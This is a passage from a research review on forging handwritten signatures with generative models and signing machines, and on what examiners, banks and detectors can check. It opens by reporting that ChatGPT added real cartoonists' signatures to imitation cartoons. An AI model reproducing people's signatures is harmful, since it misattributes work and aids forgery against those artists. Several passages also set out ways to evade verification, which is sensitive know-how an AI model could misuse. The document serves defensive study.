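Most people who want to fake a signature will not train a GAN, but they may have access to a chatbot. According to The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026), Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT was adding real cartoonists' signatures to imitation New Yorker cartoons. PCWPlus' *Az OpenAI egyszerűen nem találja a választ a ChatGPT plagizálására* reports that Nieman Lab documented this for more than a dozen professional cartoonists and reproduced it in its own tests. *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) includes the example of a generated cartoon of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry that carries Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER".

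A cartoonist's signature is easy to imitate because it appears on every published drawing and, like a logo, only has to be recognised. None of this shows whether the copies would pass a comparison with Loper's real signatures. There also seems to be no published measurement of how well a general image model copies a private person's handwriting from one or two photographs, which is the case that would matter to a bank.

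### What people make of machine-made writing

Only one published study seems to have tested whether examiners' methods work on generated signatures. Marcinowski‐Prażmowski (2025), in *Generative‐adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures*, built a GAN that forged signatures from limited examples, then examined the forgeries using traditional methods. These methods revealed features that could justify rejecting the forgeries, but most of those features came from the images' poor visual quality, which he expects could improve.

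That finding concerns the flaws of one generator, so it will soon be out of date. It also doesn't show how often a working examiner would be right, since an examiner could miss a usable flaw in a signature or misread it. The examiner error rates given earlier are all for human writing.

OSAC, which works on standards for forensic science in the United States, keeps a list of research that the field needs. In June 2025 it approved an entry titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations* (2025) and ranked it high. In it, OSAC asks whether examiners can tell AI-generated handwriting from natural writing and says that no research on this exists. That may be slightly too strong, given Marcinowski‐Prażmowski's study a few months earlier, but no test of examiners on AI writing seems to have followed.

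OSAC also points to a gap in procedure. The current American standard requires examiners to determine whether writing is original, internally consistent and complex, and whether it shows signs of speed or distortion. It is unclear whether this includes deciding if a machine made it, particularly when the examiner has only a copy. A generated signature could be fluent, consistent and complex, and so pass most of these checks. OSAC quotes Elaine Wooten, who told the field's 2025 conference that examiners have an advantage over other people in spotting computer-made signatures but that "this advantage will wane".

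Ordinary people are not much good at telling genuine signatures from forged ones to begin with. *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)* reports an experiment in which 100 people tried to recognise their own signatures. Each person signed ten times with a ballpoint pen. The experimenter scanned the signatures, traced some of them with a stylus and cleaned up the tracings on a computer, which took about six minutes each. At least a week later, each person looked at ten images, a mix of scans and tracings, and said which they thought were genuine.

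The participants were right 57.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They accepted 183 of the 450 tracings as their own signatures and rejected 241 of their 550 real ones. Only one person got all ten right. The study involved no AI. The tracings copied genuine signatures line by line, and the study tested how well people spot a copy without seeing the ink or the movement. In the study by Moshe Kam and colleagues, laypeople accepted only about 6% of non-genuine signatures, but they had six reference signatures for comparison.

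Sixteen of the signers repeated the test with one of their sheets of signatures beside them for reference, and their average score rose from 60% to 69%. Three scored 100%, but eight did no better than before or did worse. Some made mistakes because they thought a test signature was an exact tracing of one on the sheet. Examiners also treat a perfect match as suspicious, but these signers couldn't see reliably whether a match was perfect.

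Research on generators doesn't fill the gap. In *BoundInk*, for example, 30 people compared pairs of generated sentences and chose which looked more like a given writer's hand. This ranks two generators, but it doesn't show whether either generator's writing would pass as genuine.

Signing machines, such as the Autopen, write with a real pen and ink, so their signatures don't have the defects of generated images. OSAC's *Detection of Machine Writing versus Human Writing* (2025) reports that research on whether examiners can recognise machine writing is limited. It cites a workshop by Jonathan Heckeroth, based on a 2019 project at a German institute for document examination, in which participants try to tell machine-written signatures from human ones, but it gives no scores.

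OSAC lists research needs for AI-generated writing and machine writing separately, but a forger could combine the two by having a machine write out a signature that a model had generated. Bird's robots came closest to this, but they only copied existing signatures. An Autopen also copies an existing signature, and the earlier test showed that its signatures are so alike that two of them would give an examiner strong evidence that a machine wrote them. A model that generated a new version each time would remove that evidence, leaving examiners with any marks the machine leaves in the ink.

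### Did any of the forgeries vary like the writer?

For the question of natural variation, it matters where the differences between one attacker's forgeries came from.

| Attack | What the forger copied | What made the forgeries differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ballard and colleagues, from recordings | Pieces of the target's own movement | A random choice of pieces |
| Ballard and colleagues, from images | Traced shapes, with other people's timing | A random choice of pieces |
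| Bird's robots | One genuine signature at a time | Slips of the machine |
| Bird's GAN | Nobody in particular | Random noise |
| Amjad and colleagues | Signatures in a training collection | Whatever the network had learned |
| Signers' self-recognition test | One genuine signature at a time | The tracer's hand |

Bird's robots and the tracings imitated only form. Amjad and colleagues write that a close imitation can arouse suspicion because it lacks natural variation. But their quality tests measured how close a single forgery was to the genuine signatures, not how much a set of forgeries varied, so a generator that made the same perfect signature every time could have scored just as well.

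The forgeries that Ballard and colleagues assembled from recordings came closest to real variation, because the target had written every piece. But people who write larger or faster than usual tend to do so for the whole phrase, whereas the machine took neighbouring pieces from different samples. A large piece would often sit beside a small one, so the differences would partly cancel out across the phrase, as with the independently varying strokes in the previous section.

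"Crisis management" has 16 letters, or about ten pieces of average length. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a writer's letters all grow and shrink together and that the width of the phrase varies by 5%. If a forgery's ten pieces are equally wide and each varies independently by 5%, the width of the whole phrase varies by only $5\%/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.6%. The forgeries would then cluster too tightly around the writer's average width. The verifier would not reject them for this, since it checked only whether each feature was within the writer's range.

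Several forgeries together would look suspicious because their widths would vary too little. With a spread of 1.6% where 5% is normal, the formula from the previous section gives 0.70 nats of evidence per forgery from width alone. One forgery would double the odds that a machine was at work, and five would multiply them by about 33. The variations in real letters aren't perfectly correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but total time and other measures of the whole phrase should show the same narrowing. Ballard and colleagues had up to 25 forgeries of each phrase and could have looked for this narrowing, but they scored each forgery separately.

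## What can a detector check that a good generator does not supply?

A program that matches a signer's averages, and roughly matches the spread around them, can usually get one signature past a verifier that only compares it with reference signatures. But banks and examiners can also search the customer's earlier signatures for a copy, examine the ink under a microscope, find out which device made a recording, ask the signer to write something unexpected, or run software that looks for flaws typical of generators. Apart from the search through earlier signatures, these checks have little to do with natural variation.

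### Several signatures at once

To catch replays, a bank can keep every signature it accepts and compare each new one with all of them. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, the bank has to decide how alike two genuine signatures by one person can be, and that limit is hard to set. If one genuine pair in 10,000 is closer than the limit, a customer with 200 stored signatures would set off a false alarm about 2% of the time. Reducing that to 0.1% would take a limit that only one genuine pair in 200,000 falls under. Even the 765 cheques that Cox and Neumark compared would contain only one or two such pairs. With so few examples, the bank would have to set the limit very tight, and a forger could avoid detection by changing the copy slightly.

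The search also fails if the bank has never seen the original signature. The lawyers in the Howland case had both signatures in front of them, but a thief might take a signature from a courier's tablet or a lease. Organisations could pool their archives, but customers might object, and Linden and colleagues note that the file formats are often proprietary.

A generator that writes a new version each time leaves no duplicates, so the bank would have to notice that a set of signatures varies too little. By the earlier calculation, if a generator's spread is 20% too narrow, ten of its signatures multiply the odds of forgery by about 75, and twenty multiply them by about 5,600. If one batch in 1,000 is forged, ten signatures raise the probability of forgery to only 7%, while twenty raise it to 85%. A stolen chequebook might supply twenty signatures, but a loan agreement usually supplies one,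 so a thief who signs one loan at each of twenty banks gives none of them a set to test.

A bank could ask for several signatures at the counter. Linden and colleagues doubt that four are enough to represent someone's variation, and cite Sciacca's advice to collect at least eight repetitions of words and letters. Few people would sign eight times for a parcel, and eight signatures in a row show only that day's variation.

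### Ink and grooves

A pen usually presses a groove into the paper and leaves ink unevenly along it. A printer or a stamp doesn't, even if it reproduces the shape of a genuine signature perfectly. *An examination of handwritten signatures forged using photosensitive signature stamp* (Li and Liu, 2021) measured how well examiners can use this difference. To make a photosensitive stamp, someone scans a signature, prints it on film and exposes a light-sensitive pad through the film. The exposed part seals up, so ink seeps out only along the strokes. Comparing shapes can't reveal the forgery because the shape is the signer's own.

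Under a microscope, the stamped strokes usually had rough edges and looked flat where they crossed. Specks of ink often surrounded the signature, and occasionally an outline of the stamp was visible. The researchers trained five examiners for the task, and each judged 15 handwritten and 15 stamped signatures, for a total of 150 opinions.

| Method | Correct | Qualified opinion | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
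| Microscope | 142 | 3 | 5 |
| Ink tests | 60 | 2 | 88 |
| Both | 145 | 4 | 1 |

None of the opinions was wrong. After both kinds of test, doubts remained about only two signatures, which had shallow grooves in a few strokes and none of the usual marks of a stamp. The ink tests, which used infrared light, fluorescence and colour measurements, added little because they distinguished stamp ink from only three of the 15 gel pen inks, though they separated it from all the fountain pen and erasable inks.

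Real cases can be harder. Li and Liu describe one in which four examiners gave different opinions about signatures with grooves in only a few strokes. In another, the suspect confessed to stamping a signature and then adding the missing grooves by going over the strokes with an empty gel pen. Li and Liu write that any groove is enough to show that a signature is handwritten, but the second case contradicts this.

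A machine that holds a real pen would probably pass the groove and ink tests too. An examiner would then have to check how the pressure changes along the line, since a simple machine may press evenly where a hand would not. Linden and colleagues cite work by Caligiuri and Mohammed that treats a lack of variation in pressure as a sign of simulation. But that work concerned human forgers, and a better machine could vary its pressure.

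All of these checks require the original paper. A scan keeps the outline of the strokes and some of their shading, but an examiner can't measure grooves or test ink from it. Marcinowski‐Prażmowski points out that examiners often apply their methods to digital copies and may miss GAN forgeries there unless they also check the file for signs of manipulation. An office that scans its contracts and shreds the originals destroys its best evidence against printed and stamped signatures.

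### The recording and the device

A pen recording includes the smooth curves that the pen follows through the air between strokes, which don't appear on paper. Linden and colleagues cite a study by Dewhurst and colleagues that found these curves as useful as the visible strokes for telling writers apart. Some devices also record the angle of the pen. Zareen and Jabin found that this sharply reduced false acceptances on a mobile device, but two other groups found that it made their verifiers worse. Most of the 30 writers that Franke studied held the pen at between 50° and 60°, so a forger who guessed 55° would be within 5° for most of them.

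These measurements make forgery harder for someone who has only an image. They help much less against someone who has stolen a recording, because the file already contains the air movement and pen angle.

A more basic problem is that verification software receives a list of numbers, which any program can write, so the numbers cannot prove that a hand moved. The usual solution is for the device to authenticate the recording. The bank sends a new random number for each transaction, and the tablet attaches it to the recording and seals both with a secret key. An old recording then carries the wrong random number, and a file made on a laptop has no valid seal. According to Linden and colleagues, most signature tablets already use cryptography to protect the data and authenticate the device. Dynamic signatures often also carry a cryptographic link to the document.

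The seal proves that a particular tablet made the recording, but not that a person was holding the pen. A secure tablet would seal a signature that an autopen wrote. A clerk watching the customer would notice an autopen, but nobody is watching when customers sign on their own phones. A criminal who controls the phone may also be able to feed a generated recording into the signing app before the app seals it.

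If someone later disputes a recorded signature, an examiner has to judge how far to trust the measurements. Linden and colleagues recommend asking the manufacturer how reliable the measurements are and whether the device alters the data as it records. One device may also record the force along the pen and another the force perpendicular to the surface, which would be about 18% lower for a pen held at 55° to the surface. An examiner who compared the two readings directly might mistake a difference between tablets for a difference between people.

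The signing space matters too. Fazio found that some people signed more slowly when they had less room, while others' signatures did not change. Reference signatures should therefore come from the same kind of device as the signature being checked, with a similar space to sign in.

Chrysanthou, Nicolaou and colleagues describe how the handwriting laboratory of the Cyprus Police has adopted such devices (*Taking Advantage of Digitally-Captured-Signature (DCS) Technology for Everyday Casework*, 2026). They point out that examiners can also use them to collect comparison samples when the disputed writing is on paper. The recordings would show the order and speed of a person's strokes, which could help an examiner interpret the ink. But the disputed signature would have no recorded timing for comparison, and people write differently on a tablet until they get used to it. Having them write with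 an inking pen on paper laid over the tablet, as in the University of Kent experiment, would avoid most of the second problem.

### Asking for text that nobody could prepare

A thief can replay a recorded signature because the bank asks for the same writing every time. If the bank instead asked each customer to write six random digits, a recording of one string would have a one in a million chance of matching the next request, so simple replay would almost never work.

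But an attacker who has a few recordings can cut them up. With three samples of each digit, the attacker can build any six-digit string in 729 ways. Ballard and colleagues' program assembled passphrases in much the same way. Using whole words would force an attacker to collect more material, since there are more letters than digits, but the bank would also need more samples.

Unpredictable text also makes it harder to recognise the genuine writer. Dynamic time warping (DTW) works by aligning two versions of the same text. *Exploring the Boundaries of Diffusion Models for Offline Writer Identification* describes a program that identified the right writer 90.77% of the time when the text was the same, but did worse when the text differed because it did not fully separate the content from the handwriting style. The customer also loses the advantage of years of practice, since hardly anyone has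 practised writing a number like "482913".

Generators that can write any text make this check weaker still. A time limit of a few seconds would stop a human forger from practising, but it probably wouldn't stop a program. The amount of a person's handwriting the attacker has still matters. Xiong and colleagues found that generators imitate a stranger's handwriting poorly from a single word, so people are better protected if little of their handwriting is in circulation.

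Unpredictable text can also show whether a human is writing, without identifying the person. *Telling Human and Machine Handwriting Apart* (Leiva, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking users to write anything by hand and checking whether a machine produced the movement. According to the paper, some websites have started to use handwritten puzzles for this purpose. An earlier design had users trace a mathematical equation. These checks work only if software can recognise machine-made movement.

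### Software that looks for machine-made writing

Leiva and colleagues tested this on ten public collections of signatures, characters, gestures and pointing movements. They made an artificial version of each sample with each of seven programs, including DeepWriteSYN, a GAN, a diffusion model and two versions of the sigma-lognormal model. They trained a small recurrent network to tell human samples from artificial ones, using only the changes in position and time from one recorded point to the next. Its average equal error rate (EER) was 1.4%, and training on a tenth of the data worked about as well.

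This detector doesn't need reference signatures, because it looks for signs of a machine within a single movement. Leiva and colleagues think human writing contains tiny irregularities that generators smooth out. If so, a generator could match how a person's signatures vary from one to the next and still be detected because each signature is too smooth.

The network may have distinguished human from generated handwriting partly by the timing of the measurements. Many of the human recordings came from devices that took measurements at uneven intervals, while several of the programs produced points at perfectly regular ones. The network's input included these intervals, and its results were worse when it was given only the pen's speed. If it did rely partly on timing, an attacker could copy the uneven timing of a real device. This is a guess, and it would not explain results on collections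 whose recordings were already regular.

In most experiments, the probability that the detector gave a random machine-made sample a more suspicious score than a random human one was close to 100%. In three experiments, it was 71% or 86%. Two of those three involved signatures from the Biosecure collection, with copies made by the sigma-lognormal model and by a diffusion model.

If one signature in 1,000 came from a machine, only about 7% of the signatures flagged by even a detector with an EER of 1.4% would be machine-made.

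Detectors for images have similar scores:

- Carriere, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Forgeries*, trained a small network that recognised handwriting from diffusion models with 90% accuracy. The best clues were marks from the real world in the genuine samples, which the generators had left out, rather than errors in the generated letters.
- Hamadene, Ouahabi and Hadid (2023), in *Deepfakes Signatures Detection in the Handcrafted Features Space*, detected 98.67% of synthetic signatures when the real ones came from the CEDAR collection, and 94.05% when they came from GPDS-300.
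- Hao and Zheng (2025), in *Research on Detecting AI-Generated Forged Handwritten Signatures via Data-Efficient Image Transformers*, made forgeries with font-creation software from Huawei, Baidu and Shouji. Their network identified nearly 100% of the Huawei and Baidu signatures and 97.76% of the Shouji ones, with an overall accuracy of 98.46%.

An attacker could probably print a generated page and scan it, which would add real marks and remove the clues that Carriere and colleagues found. Hamadene and colleagues took all their synthetic signatures from one collection and the real ones from others, so their detector may have learned differences between the collections, such as how the images were prepared. Writing produced by font software is also easy to detect, since an ordinary font draws the same letter the same way every time.

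None of these scores shows how well a detector would do on a generator it has never seen. When Leiva and colleagues trained their detector on one collection and tested it on the others, it still did reasonably well. Those tests changed the writers, devices and symbols, but the researchers describe no test that left a generator out of training. They acknowledge that their method needs examples of machine-made movement, and suggest the alternative of training on human writing alone and flagging anything unusual.

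Research on other kinds of image suggests that signature detectors may fail on generators they weren't trained on. *ForensicFormer* (2026) cites a method that detected 99% of images from known GANs, but reports that detectors trained on one GAN, StyleGAN2, fail on its successor and on diffusion models. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) also finds that detectors trained only on GAN images struggle with diffusion images. Editing an image can hide the remaining traces, and offices routinely compress, print and rescan signatures. Detectors can learn to recognize a generator's output from examples, as Bird's verifier did with his GAN, but the attacker can then switch to a different generator.

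### Watermarks and protected handwriting

A watermark avoids this problem because the recipient looks for a mark that only genuine signatures carry. AuthSig, the generator by Zhang and colleagues, hides a 48-bit message in each signature. A person registers a few samples, and the service generates a new image of their signature for each document. The message leads to a record of the document, the signer and the expiry date. If someone pastes the signature from one contract into another, the message still leads to the record for the first contract.

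Zhang and colleagues damaged the images and tried to read the message back. Accuracy was above 98% in most tests of compression, blurring, noise and colour changes, and 93.7% when they doubled the brightness, which erased some faint strokes. They also tested printing, which an ordinary cryptographic signature can't survive. They printed 205 signatures on two printers and captured them with a scanner and three phones, and accuracy was between 96.6% and 98.8%.

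These figures are apparently the share of bits recovered, since the worst rival methods scored about 50%, the same as guessing. If each bit has a 98% chance of being right, all 48 will be right only 38% of the time, so the service has to tolerate some errors. If it allows up to six wrong bits and the errors are independent, it would accept more than 99.9% of genuine marks even at 97% accuracy per bit. With the same allowance, a random message would match a given record about once in 20 million tries.

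Zhang and colleagues tested the watermark against accidental damage, but not against an attacker trying to write a valid message. The watermark also protects only people who check it. Someone who receives a printed contract and has never heard of AuthSig will see a normal signature, whether or not it contains a message. The service also becomes a target, because it can generate the signature of everyone who has registered. With this system, trust depends on the service's records, and the handwriting mainly hides the message.

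InkShield, by Xiong and colleagues, is designed to prevent forgery. Before someone posts their handwriting, the program chooses another writer with a very different style and adjusts the edges of the strokes so that the style a generator extracts is less like the owner's and more like the other writer's. No pixel changes by more than 16 of the 255 grey levels.

InkShield works well only against the generator that its designers used to build it. Even against that generator, four existing tools for photographs and art did nearly as well, cutting matches to the right writer to between 2.5% and 4.1%, compared with 2% for InkShield. InkShield's main advantage is therefore that it leaves the blank paper untouched, while the other tools add visible marks.

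Small changes to grey levels are probably easy to undo. If a forger converts the image to pure black and white, most of the altered pixels will end up the same colour as they would have without protection. The experiments did not test this attack. InkShield also can't protect handwriting that is already online or on paper that someone else has.
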